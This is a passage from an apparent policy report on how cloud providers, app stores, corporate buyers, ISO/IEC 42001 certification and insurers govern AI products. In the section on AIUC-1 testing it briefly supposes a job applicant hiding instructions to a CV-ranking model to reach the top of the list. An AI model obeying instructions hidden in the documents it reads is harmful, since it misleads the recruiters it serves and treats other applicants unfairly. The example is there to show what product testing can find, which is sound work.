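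Microsoft did not mention content filters or abuse monitoring in its public statements on the case. Both were probably poorly suited to detecting mass surveillance, because an ordinary phone call contains no violence or hatred for a classifier to flag, even if someone recorded it illegally. The signs of mass surveillance are the volume of data and the number of people it concerns, which is closer to what Javadi and colleagues had proposed to measure.

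The cut-off may have changed little for the military. *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, noted that the military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and that Microsoft would not say how it would stop the work from moving to one of them. An Israeli security official said the decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the campaign against Microsoft's Israeli military contracts, called it an unprecedented win but complained that most of the contract remained in place.

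Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported the end of the investigation on 4 June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* gives the same factual findings as in September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use was allowed, and cited press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a rival cloud. If the ministry did move the data, Microsoft's refusal may have changed only where it was stored.

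Microsoft also promised to improve its checks before signing national security contracts and to look more closely at how employees handle security clearances from foreign governments. Staff can now report suspected misuse anonymously through an internal portal. The new measures depend mainly on people noticing a problem, which is how this one was discovered.

Journalists and employees got Microsoft to enforce a rule against mass surveillance that it already had. That fits the relay account, although here the pressure came from people outside government and the customer was a state.

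### Blocked work, exempt customers and open-weight models

The Storm-2139 and Israeli cases are well known partly because Microsoft announced them. Routine enforcement is much harder for outsiders to assess, because the monitoring documentation from Microsoft, AWS and Google describes how they can suspend a customer but doesn't give the number of customers warned or suspended.

The filters' mistakes are more visible because customers complain about them. AWS acknowledges that Bedrock's safety mechanisms cannot tell malicious intent from a legitimate need. Its examples of legitimate need are police analysts reading threats, health workers processing notes from crisis interventions, and moderators reviewing reports of abusive posts.

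Rehman (2025) described similar trouble on Azure, asking on Microsoft's support forum what to do about bots that could not process valid customer information. A Microsoft support moderator replied that the default filters can block legitimate inputs, especially those containing personal information, and suggested setting up a custom filter.

That advice doesn't help a customer who has already relaxed the filters as far as Microsoft permits. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a start-up in this position. Its filters blocked only content rated high, but in April 2026 they blocked a prompt in which the company could find nothing harmful. The company removed anything that might be misread, and the prompt was blocked again. It then applied to have its filters modified because its product has to process sensitive data. Microsoft rejected the application because the start-up was "Unmanaged",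 and said it was not accepting applications for managed status.

One forum post can't show how common such refusals are, but the refusal follows from Microsoft's published policy. A firm without an account team or a place in an eligible programme can't get approval, however good its reason. The 2022 restrictions on face recognition had excluded small firms in the same way.

Google has gone further for its larger customers by exempting them automatically. In September 2025 the exemption covered customers who paid by invoice. By August 2026 it covered those with a Cloud Master Agreement, which is separate from Google's standard online terms. Customers on the standard terms could still request an exemption in August, but by November Google no longer listed that option for its ordinary models.

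There are reasonable arguments for treating large customers differently. The provider knows who they are and has a contract with them, and many have their own compliance departments. Hospitals and banks may also be unable to let outsiders read their data. A company with a reputation and a large contract to lose is probably less likely to misuse a model than a new account holder.

The two Microsoft cases show the weakness of that reasoning. The Israeli defence ministry was an established customer, but that did not prevent the use that Microsoft eventually stopped. Storm-2139 got in through the accounts of legitimate customers, and a provider that knows an account holder well may know nothing about the person using a stolen key. A large customer can also do more harm than a small one, so the exemptions remove human review from some of the accounts where a failure would matter most.

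Open-weight models, whose makers have released the weights for download, are a bigger gap. The filters and monitoring described above mostly apply when the cloud company hosts a model and customers send it requests. Azure customers can instead have a model's weights installed on virtual machines reserved for them. They manage those machines themselves and do not get the default filters that come with a hosted model. Customers can also download a model and run it wherever they like, and are then responsible for how it processes data.

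The cloud company's acceptable-use policy still applies when a customer rents a machine, but the company has much less evidence of what the customer is doing. It could not tell a nudify app from an ordinary photo editor using only the billing records and basic hardware data that Heim and colleagues described.

The limit is only partly technical, because AWS monitors customised versions of its own Nova models when customers run them on SageMaker, its service for building and running models. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, automated classifiers may rate inputs and outputs for harm, and the system looks for recurring patterns and blocks apparent child abuse images, without storing the content or letting staff read it. AWS could presumably offer similar monitoring for other companies' open-weight models on the same service.

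Monitoring would be much harder on an ordinary rented server, where the customer controls the software and can remove any built-in filter. A provider that insisted on inspecting everything would also break the promise of privacy that many customers pay for. The maker of a nudify app can therefore avoid Azure's filters by renting a server and installing an image model without safeguards. If the maker sells the result as a phone app, the app store may be the first company to check what it does.

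## 2023 to 2025: App-store rules and age ratings for AI apps

Apple seems to have begun restricting AI apps before it had a published rule about them. In early March 2023 it held up an update to the email app BlueMail that used OpenAI's ChatGPT to draft messages from a user's earlier emails and calendar. MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* reported that Apple's reviewers worried that the tool could write something unsuitable for children. They asked BlueMail's maker, Blix, either to raise the app's age rating from 4+ to 17+ or to filter the content.

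Blix replied that BlueMail already had a filter and that a 17+ label could drive away new users. It also complained that other apps promoting ChatGPT-like features had no such restriction. Apple said that it was looking into the complaint and that Blix could appeal. 9to5Mac pointed out that Blix had already helped found a group that campaigns against Apple's App Store commission, and that a court had dismissed its patent lawsuit against Apple. TheWrap's *Apple Rejects ChatGPT-Powered Email App Update; Demands Age Restriction (Report)* said that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, had seen documents, so the story did not rest only on Blix's word.

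MacRumors suspected that Apple was setting a general requirement for AI apps, because Microsoft's Bing app, which had just gained a chatbot, was rated 17+ in Apple's store but not in Google's. Bing's rating is weak evidence for this, since unrestricted web access was enough for a 17+ rating under Apple's old scale. A search app probably qualified even without a chatbot.

Apple offered Blix a choice between a filter, which would limit what the model could write, and a 17+ rating, which would warn parents about the model's output without changing it.

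### How app review works

To publish an app, a developer uploads the software with a description and screenshots, and answers a questionnaire that the store uses to calculate the age rating. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) also require a working login for the reviewers and specific notes on anything new. The app's servers have to be running during the review, which matters for AI apps because the model usually runs on a server.

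Apple scans every app for malware and promises that experts review each one. It received 7.77 million submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.93 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). In 2025 it used both people and AI to evaluate more than 9.1 million submissions, about 25,000 a day, and rejected over two million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). These totals cover apps of every kind, so they don't measure how strict Apple was with AI apps. Google also combines AI with human review, using language models to search submissions for signs of sexual content or hate speech and flag them for its staff, according to Sharma's *Enabling safe AI experiences on Google Play* (2024).

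After a rejection, the app maker can ask Apple's reviewers for an explanation, fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. If an app is already in the store, Apple does not delay its bug fixes over a rule violation unless the violation concerns law or safety. Apple can remove a published app, and it expels app makers who try to trick the reviewers.

Most appeals against app removal fail. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* explains that most of the apps in these appeals had been removed for illegality or fraud. App makers in the EU can also use a complaints procedure required by EU law, but they filed only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, according to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

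App review works best for software that does the same thing each time. A reviewer can try only a few of the prompts that users will later type into a chatbot. Apple forbids hidden features, but a reviewer may be unable to detect one that the app maker switches on later.

### Google Play's policy on AI-generated content

On 25 October 2023 Google announced a policy that 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023) called the store's first standalone policy for generative AI. The only new requirement was that, from early 2024, apps had to let users report offensive AI-generated content without leaving the app. *Announcing Policy Updates To Support App Quality on Google Play* (Newton, 2023) presented the rest as a reminder that Google's existing rules also applied to AI apps.

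Google's AI policy covers chatbots that are a central feature of an app, image generators, and apps that use AI to make voice or video recordings of real people. It exempts apps that only host AI-generated content, apps whose only feature is summarising content that AI did not generate, and productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature. Google lists an email app with AI-suggested drafts as an example of an exempt app. The BlueMail feature that Apple wanted to label 17+ would therefore fall outside the policy, though Google Play's other rules would still apply.

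App makers are responsible for what their apps generate, whichever company trained the model. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires them to prohibit banned content and to prevent their apps from generating it. Its examples include non-consensual sexual deepfakes, voice recordings that aid scams, deceptive election material, forged official documents and malicious code. The policy also bans AI apps whose main purpose is sexual gratification.

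User reports go to the app maker, and Google tells app makers to use them to improve their filters. That may work for a chatbot that insults its user, but it does little about fake nudes, because the person who asked for the picture has no reason to report it and the person shown in it may never have opened the app.

In June 2024 Google added guidance on testing, in which Sharma told app makers to test their AI features in a range of situations, including with prompts meant to manipulate the model into producing harmful content. Sharma also told them to start documenting the tests, because Google "may ask to review" the records in future. According to Aquino's *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), by August 2026 Google was repeatedly testing AI apps itself and wanted app makers to have those records ready.

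Google left the choice of safeguards largely to app makers. Its *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* refers them to Google's Secure AI Framework and an outside guide for testing, and to model providers' advice on filters. An app maker could therefore meet much of Google's policy by turning on safeguards its model's developer already offered.

### Apps that made fake nudes

In April 2024 the technology news site 404 Media found image generators in Apple's App Store whose makers advertised them as a way to create nude pictures of people without their consent. Apple removed three apps, but only after the reporters sent it links to the apps and their advertisements. Apple already banned pornographic apps, but its reviewers had missed these, perhaps because such an app can look like an ordinary image generator to someone who hasn't seen its advertisements.

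Google's June 2024 guidance also covered advertising. Sharma warned that Google might remove an app if its maker advertised it for an inappropriate use on any platform. Google said it wrote the guidance because app makers wanted clearer requirements. The guidance came less than two months after the Apple removals, so the press coverage may also have influenced Google.

Members of both parties in Congress then wrote to the heads of Apple and Google, citing the 404 Media investigation and asking what they were doing about such images. They also wrote to Microsoft, because people had used its Designer tool to make fake sexual images of Taylor Swift, 404 Media reported. This fits the relay account, since reporters found the apps and Apple removed the ones they had identified before politicians asked questions. Both Apple and Google were still offering nudify apps in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's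 *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026).

### Apple's new age ratings

In July 2025 Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ age ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and kept 4+ and 9+. It re-rated every existing app using the answers its developer had already given, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings*. Developers then had to answer extra questions about parental and other in-app controls, the app's capabilities, medical or wellness topics, and violence.

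In the announcement on its developer news page, Apple required app makers to consider how every feature, "including AI assistants and chatbot functionality", affected how often sensitive content appeared. Apple had treated AI-written text as content when it reviewed BlueMail in 2023, and it now told all app makers to do the same.

Apple gave app makers until 31 January 2026 to answer the new questions. Those who missed the deadline could not submit updates until they had answered. This was a serious penalty for makers who regularly fixed bugs, though a mild one for those whose apps seldom changed.

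Apple's *Set an app age rating* describes how an app maker gets a rating:

1. The app maker ticks the controls and capabilities that the app has, such as parental controls, web access or advertising.
2. For each type of sensitive content, it selects how often that content appears.
3. Apple calculates the rating from the answers. In effect, the answer with the highest minimum age decides it.
4. The app maker can choose a higher rating than the calculated one but not a lower one. It has to choose a higher one if its own terms of use set a higher minimum age.

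The fourth step requires the store's age rating to reflect any higher minimum age that the app maker has set. If a chatbot's terms require users to be 18, its maker can't leave a calculated rating of 13+ in place.

Apple's *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025) explains that parents can block downloads of apps rated above an age they choose. If they set no limit, the rating is only a recommendation, and a teenager can ignore it except where newer age-verification laws, such as the one in Texas, add other checks.

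### Rating a companion chatbot

Suppose an app offers a *companion chatbot*, an AI character that keeps its user company and remembers earlier conversations. The character cannot access the web. The app maker does not tick "messaging and chat", because Apple uses that term for users talking to one another. These answers give the app a 4+ rating, but its final rating depends on what the character says. The table applies the scale in Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* as of December 2026.

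| What the character does | Apple's category | Rating if infrequent | Rating if frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swears | Profanity or crude humour | 9+ | 13+ |
| Makes innuendos or talks about abuse | Mature or suggestive themes | 9+ | 16+ |
| Gives advice on medication | Medical or treatment information | 13+ | 16+ |
| Has sensual conversations | Sexual content or nudity | 13+ | 18+ |
| Describes sex explicitly | Graphic sexual content and nudity | Not allowed in the store | Not allowed in the store |

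If the character occasionally does everything in the first four rows, the app is rated 13+. If the sensual conversations are frequent, it is rated 18+. Apple doesn't define "frequent" with a number, so the app maker has to judge.

That judgement is harder for a chatbot than for a film or a game with a fixed script. One user may never flirt with the character, while another does so every night. A new app has no past conversations from which to estimate an average, and even a good average would be a poor guide to what a particular 13-year-old will see. The app maker also has a commercial reason to prefer the lower rating, because more users can then download the app.

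Apple later removed this choice. Since 16 November 2026 the questionnaire has asked about dating and relationships, a category that includes a virtual companion that "engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Answering yes gives the app an 18+ rating, however rarely this happens, and every app maker must answer by 12 January 2027. Apple said the new questions were partly meant to keep ratings in line with local regulations, and Brazil requires an 18 rating for this category. Before the change, the maker of a chatbot that was only occasionally romantic could have answered truthfully and received a 13+ rating.

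Some apps offer many chatbots, and one age rating may not suit them all. In November 2025 Apple clarified its rule for apps that offer mini games, chatbots and other software that is not built into the app. These apps must let users identify content that exceeds the app's age rating. They must also use a "verified or declared age" to keep underage users away from that content, though a declared age may just be one the user typed in.

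### Permission to share data with third-party AI

The same revision of the guidelines, dated 13 November 2025, made explicit that an existing privacy rule covers AI. An app must clearly disclose where it will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. For example, a photo app must tell users and get their permission before it sends their portraits to another company's model, and mentioning this in a privacy policy would not be enough.

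Apple's rule goes further than the law in some places. The United States had no general federal privacy law at the time. The GDPR requires companies to tell people how they use personal data, but sometimes allows them to process it without consent. Apple was also protecting its own interests. An app that uses Apple's on-device models does not have to send data to another AI company, so the rule probably makes those models a little more attractive to app makers.

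Read literally, Apple's guideline requires permission from the person whose data is shared, but an app can ask only its own user. An email assistant like BlueMail's, for example, would send the model messages that other people had written to the user. The rule also doesn't address harmful output, so a nudify app that asks for permission before uploading a photo complies with it.

### How much the stores added

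The content bans added little to what leading model developers already required. OpenAI's usage policies in 2023 also prohibited malware, fraud, harassment and sexual content, so an app maker that followed them would have broken few of Google's rules. But the stores' rules applied to more apps, including those that ran open-weight models on rented servers and so weren't covered by model developers' monitoring or cloud filters. The stores could provide a missing safeguard for these apps if their reviewers noticed what the apps did.

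Some of the other requirements had no obvious counterpart in developers' policies. Google's reporting button and Apple's age ratings are store features, and Apple's permission rule protects users from having their data sent to the developer without their knowledge.

The stores also went beyond the law in places. When Google announced its reporting rule in October 2023, the United States had no federal statute on AI-generated content in apps, and the EU had yet to adopt its AI Act. Google does not appear to have been responding to a particular scandal or official demand. Apple's age ratings are less clearly voluntary, because Texas, Utah and Louisiana adopted laws in 2025 that made app stores responsible for checking users' ages. Apple's guidelines also require app makers to comply with the law wherever they offer their apps, so a new ban on nudify apps becomes a condition of staying in the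 store without Apple having to change its guidelines.

Much of the system depends on what app makers report about their own apps. They estimate how often their chatbots produce sensitive content, and they keep the test records. Until 2026, Google had said only that it might ask for those records. Apple tells app makers in its guidelines to answer the rating questions "honestly" and warns that a wrong rating could prompt an inquiry from regulators.

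A reviewer can overrule an app maker's answers, as Apple's reviewers tried to do with BlueMail. In South Korea and Brazil, public authorities can issue an official rating that replaces the one based on the app maker's answers. In most other countries, Apple's reviewers are responsible for checking the answers, and they had about 25,000 submissions a day to review in 2025.

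## 2023 to 2026: Corporate buyers and ISO/IEC 42001 certification

A company that sells AI to other businesses may never submit an app to Apple or Google. Its customers' purchasing departments check the company instead, mostly with methods they already used for other software.

A large buyer usually starts with a questionnaire about what data the supplier will handle, where it will store that data and who can see it. Because the supplier writes the answers itself, the buyer also asks for outside evidence. This may be a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm describes and tests the supplier's security controls, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The contract that follows may set a deadline for reporting a breach, forbid the supplier to train models on the buyer's data, require zero data retention or give the buyer a right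 to audit the supplier. Audits take up both sides' time, so many buyers probably use that right only after something has gone wrong.

Microsoft publishes its rules for suppliers, which makes it the easiest large buyer to study. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2023) describes the programme when it had no category for AI. Each supplier that handled personal or confidential data declared what it would do with the data, and confirmed every year that it met Microsoft's data protection requirements. Suppliers with riskier work also had to pay an independent assessor or submit certificates. Microsoft then gave each supplier a status of Green or Red. Its purchasing software checked for Green before new work could go ahead, so managers did not have to remember to check.

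### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Buyers had no comparable certificate for AI until December 2023, when the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001. IEC (2023) calls it the world's first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. According to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, it applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Both a model developer and a bank that only uses other companies' chatbots can therefore get a certificate.

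The binding requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. *What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) lists their subjects as context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The organisation first decides which products and departments the system will cover. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, decide what to do about each one, carry out those decisions and keep records. The organisation then audits itself and corrects what it finds.

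Annex A adds 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives, as Mohandas explains. They include controls on the data used to build a system, the information given to users and the division of responsibility with suppliers. An organisation doesn't have to adopt every control. It writes a *statement of applicability* that lists the controls it has chosen and gives reasons for leaving out the others.

The *AI system impact assessment* is the part of ISO/IEC 42001 that deals most directly with the public. The organisation must assess how its system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. It must record the results, consider them in its risk assessment, and repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals or before a significant change.

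To get a certificate, an organisation hires a certification body, usually a private company, which audits it in two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2 they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The organisation has to deal with any serious failings before it gets the certificate, which lasts three years. The auditors return every year for a smaller surveillance audit and do a fuller one before renewal.

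An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management process. The standard contains no test of a model's behaviour, no maximum error rate and no list of requests that a chatbot must refuse. An organisation has to define how it will check its AI systems, and auditors look for evidence that it did so, but the organisation chooses the tests and pass marks itself.

This approach is defensible because the same standard has to work for software that reads hospital scans and for a shop's chatbot, and no single test would suit both. A fixed test would also become outdated quickly. But the certificate does not prove that a product is safe.

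Buyers also need to read the scope statement, because a certificate may cover only some of a company's products. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes the certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, and for Copilot Chat. A customer that wants its own certificate can use Microsoft's as supporting evidence, but must hire an assessor to examine how the customer has set up and runs Copilot.

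### Microsoft adds AI to its supplier rules

Version 10 of Microsoft's data protection requirements took effect on 23 September 2024, according to Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements*. It added a Section K, with 18 requirements for suppliers whose services involved AI. Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification and the assessments that Microsoft accepts, so it had a commercial interest in explaining the change.

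Several requirements concerned the product itself. Microsoft (2024) told suppliers to carry out *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail, and to fix the weaknesses before deployment. Suppliers had to state acceptable error rates for each intended use and log hallucinations and reported misuse. They also had to disclose any demographic groups known to be at risk of worse service. Their incident plans had to state how long it would take to switch off a feature or restore an earlier version of the system.

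A supplier could use either an independent assessment or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to prove that it met Section K. Microsoft required the certificate for any "Sensitive Use", meaning one where the system could foreseeably affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) gives credit scoring, medical diagnosis and university admissions as examples.

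Schellman compared the 18 requirements with ISO/IEC 42001 and found a counterpart for every one except red teaming, though it suggested that red teaming would still help a company assess its risks. Microsoft required ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the most sensitive products, even though it did not cover red teaming. The supplier still had to confirm that it had done this testing, and Microsoft could ask for evidence, but an outsider would not necessarily have checked.

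Microsoft seems to have taken much of Section K from its Responsible AI Standard, which it published in June 2022 for its own product teams. The Standard already had very similarly worded requirements on intended uses and on groups at risk of worse service. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI joined the departments running the supplier programme some time between October 2023 and April 2025. In this variant of the repetition account, a developer extends its in-house rules to its suppliers.

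Those rules could still be stricter for a small supplier than anything the law required. Microsoft could anticipate the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but those duties were still years away.

### Version 12

Microsoft revised the rules again in March 2026. Its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) applies them to more suppliers, but the accompanying requirements contain less about how a product behaves. Section K now has 13 items.

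| | Version 11 (April 2025) | Version 12 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs outside assurance on AI | Suppliers that own or control the AI system | Those suppliers, and any that deploy or run another company's system |
| Sensitive uses | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate compulsory | No separate category; certificate or independent assessment |
| Red teaming | Required before deployment | No requirement |
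| Groups at risk of worse service | Supplier must disclose them | No requirement |
| Practices banned outright | No such item | Supplier may not use AI in a "prohibited practice" |
| Who may assess Section K | Assessors on Microsoft's preferred list | Any assessor with suitable qualifications |

Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) calls the revision mainly a consolidation. In *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, Sefchick (2026) of SC&H interprets the removal of red teaming as a move from a single test towards "broader operational accountability". Both are audit firms that sell these assessments.

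Consolidation explains some of the changes. Microsoft merged overlapping items on training, accountability and monitoring, and dropped red teaming, the one item that Schellman could not match to ISO/IEC 42001. But consolidation doesn't explain why Microsoft dropped the disclosure about demographic groups, for which Schellman had found several counterparts in the standard. Some duties concerning the product remain, as Microsoft (2026) still tells suppliers to consider bias in their risk assessments, define acceptable error rates and document their protection against jailbreaks. The new version also keeps a definition of red teaming, though no requirement now uses the term.

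The EU AI Act uses the term "prohibited practice" for the uses of AI that it bans. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Microsoft's supplier requirements use the term without defining it, but Microsoft probably means the EU's list, since the requirements also direct suppliers who need AI training to a Microsoft resource on the Act's AI literacy duty. The original bans were already in force, so on this point Microsoft was passing on existing law. It may also have extended the law's reach, because the supplier programme is worldwide and the rule would apply even to suppliers with no European business.

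### A supplier that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm offers Microsoft an online service that reads job applicants' CVs and ranks them for recruiters. The firm designed the ranking system around another company's language model and runs it on a rented cloud. Under version 12, the firm would go through these steps.

1. The Microsoft team that wants the service enrols the firm. As a new supplier, it can't start work until it has finished the process, according to Microsoft's *SSPA*.
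2. The firm completes a profile. It declares that it will process personal data on Microsoft's behalf, that it will do so outside Microsoft's network, that it sells software as a service and that it uses a subcontractor, its cloud host. It also declares its AI. It could count as a "publisher", because it controls the ranking system, and as a "deployer", because it runs another company's model.
3. It has 90 days to answer every requirement that applies and sign the answers. If it marks an item as not applicable, it has to explain why. Microsoft's supplier team can't grant extensions.
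4. It provides outside evidence. For privacy and security it can submit ISO certificates or an independent assessment, and its contract may specifically require an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the service. For AI it chooses between an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an assessment against Section K. It pays for either one.
5. Microsoft reviews the evidence and turns the firm's status to Green, which allows purchase orders to go through. The firm repeats the exercise every year.

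If the firm has an assessment, the assessor's final letter cannot list any unmet requirements, so the firm has to fix any problems before submitting it. Microsoft therefore learns that the firm passed, but may not learn what the firm had to fix.

If the firm prefers the certificate, it has to define a scope that includes the ranking service. In its impact assessment, it might identify applicants with career breaks as people who could lose out. It would then decide how to test for this, record the results and show the auditors that somebody acted on them. The auditors would not normally run CVs through the system themselves. They might object if the firm had compared results for men and women but ignored age, although the standard does not list the groups whose results a firm must compare.

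Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that allows employers to use an automated tool to screen people for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must compare how the tool selects or scores people by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law covers only one city and a few characteristics, but it requires auditors to measure what the tool does, whereas a firm can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without publishing any such measurement.

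A year earlier, under version 11, Microsoft would probably have required the certificate from this firm. Microsoft's examples of sensitive uses did not include hiring, but a job is plainly a life opportunity. The firm would also have had to tell Microsoft about any groups known to be at risk of worse results. Version 12 is less strict on the firm in both respects, but stricter on a competitor that only sets up and runs someone else's ranking tool, because version 11 required outside assurance only from suppliers that owned or controlled the system.

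The new ban might affect the firm if it added video interviews. The AI Act prohibits most systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, and the European Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace. If Microsoft follows the EU's definition, the firm could lose the contract by adding a feature that scores applicants' enthusiasm.

A Red status blocks new orders, and a supplier that leaves its tasks unfinished may also lose its account in Microsoft's payment system. Since March 2026, Microsoft has been able to give a supplier Red status for failing to produce evidence on request. These penalties are serious for a small company whose main customer is Microsoft. But Microsoft's guides don't include figures on how many suppliers received Red status over Section K, or changed a product to avoid that status.

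### Certified companies and the demand for certificates

The large AI sellers obtained certificates soon after the standard appeared. AWS announced a certificate covering four services, including Bedrock, in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Microsoft followed in 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and in July of that year for two more products. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reported that the July certification included the OpenAI models on Azure. That certification concerned Microsoft's management of the Azure service, so it does not necessarily cover how OpenAI trains its models.

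In November 2025 Microsoft added a certification for Microsoft 365 from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Om_Vaiti (2025) announced on Microsoft's blog that it combines ISO/IEC 42001 with documents that anyone can read in a public registry. Buyers can compare published answers, and sellers don't have to fill in a new questionnaire for every customer.

These companies presumably expected business customers to ask for certificates, though they may also have wanted the publicity. It is harder to tell how many customers did ask. Microsoft's programme is good evidence of demand from one buyer, because it sets out what happens to suppliers that don't comply. But most AI suppliers in the programme have always been able to choose an independent assessment instead of certification, and since March 2026 all of them can.

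Other signs are weaker. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts the international text unchanged as a national standard, which makes it easier for Indian buyers to cite but doesn't show that they do. Much of the advice comes from firms that sell audits. Schellman, one such firm, saw "clear indications" in version 10 that Microsoft had embraced ISO/IEC 42001. That was a fair reading in 2024, but Microsoft has since removed the only case in which it required the certificate.

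### Whether certificates change conduct

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a good study of its effects. AWS's certificate, one of the earliest, doesn't come up for renewal until late 2027. The closest precedent with a long record is ISO 14001, a 1996 standard for environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets out a management process and leaves performance targets to the company, so it contains no limits on pollution. It also spread partly because large buyers, including Ford and General Motors, required their suppliers to be certified.

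*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. It found that facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate complied better with the law, even after allowing for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek one. This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, but the ISO 14001 management system helped facilities follow rules that the state had already written and inspectors enforced, and most AI suppliers have few such rules.

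The effect also depends on how well a company implements the standard. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented it well improved their environmental performance more than those that implemented it poorly. Both groups had the same certificate, so a customer could not have told them apart by asking for it.

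Auditors may fail to report companies that implement the standard poorly, because the companies they audit usually choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have their pollution audited, and each factory normally hired its own auditor. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

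A supplier seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification picks and pays the certification body, much as in the usual arrangement in Gujarat. National accreditation bodies supervise many certification bodies, which gives some protection. Microsoft's independent assessments also have the weakness that the supplier chooses and pays the assessor. SC&H advertises compliance in "60 days or less" and a competitive price, which appeal to suppliers but don't show Microsoft how thorough the assessor will be. Microsoft used to limit Section K assessments to firms on its preferred list, but dropped this restriction in version 12.

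The comparison with pollution audits may make AI audits look more reliable than they are. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, however honest, mostly compares a company's records with its own plans, whereas a pollution auditor measures smoke against a legal limit, and a second auditor can repeat the measurement.

Information security would be a closer comparison than smoke, but research on ISO/IEC 27001 has mostly examined certified companies' financial results. Those results don't show whether certified companies have fewer breaches, let alone whether certification was the reason.

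On this evidence, certification probably helps somewhat at companies that already intended to manage their AI carefully, because it gives them a structure and a yearly deadline. It is a poor way to identify companies that had no such intention.

### Certifying behaviour, and insurance

Some newer schemes test the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, created AIUC-1, a standard for *AI agents*. These are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An outside auditor reviews an applicant's safeguards, as under ISO/IEC 42001, and testers attack the agent itself, for instance by trying to make it leak data, give harmful answers or act without permission. Companies have to repeat the tests at least every three months, because an agent may behave differently after its maker changes the underlying model.

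For the firm that ranks job applicants, such a test could reveal that an applicant can reach the top of the list by hiding instructions to the model in their CV. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would learn this only if the firm had run a similar test itself.

The start-up's founders want to link certification to insurance. An insurer that covers an AI agent loses money when the agent causes damage, so it has an incentive to demand honest tests. An auditor paid by the supplier may lack that incentive. Similarly, fire insurers in the late nineteenth century paid for the early testing of electrical equipment at what became Underwriters Laboratories.

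Some other insurers have begun to cover losses from AI, while others have moved to exclude them. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses caused by AI that performs badly. It assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if performance later falls well below the level it assessed. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts policy wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude damage caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A company whose policy has such a clause must bear the risk itself or find special cover, and the seller of that cover will probably want to know how the product behaves.

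The theory depends on whether insurers can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. AI insurers have few claims to learn from so far, whereas fire insurers had many fires. They can price common failures, such as a chatbot promising refunds its owner never authorised, sooner than rare and very large ones. They also care about losses that someone can claim for. A job applicant who never learns that a model ranked her last is unlikely to sue, so the harm may not affect anyone's premium.

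### Governments as buyers

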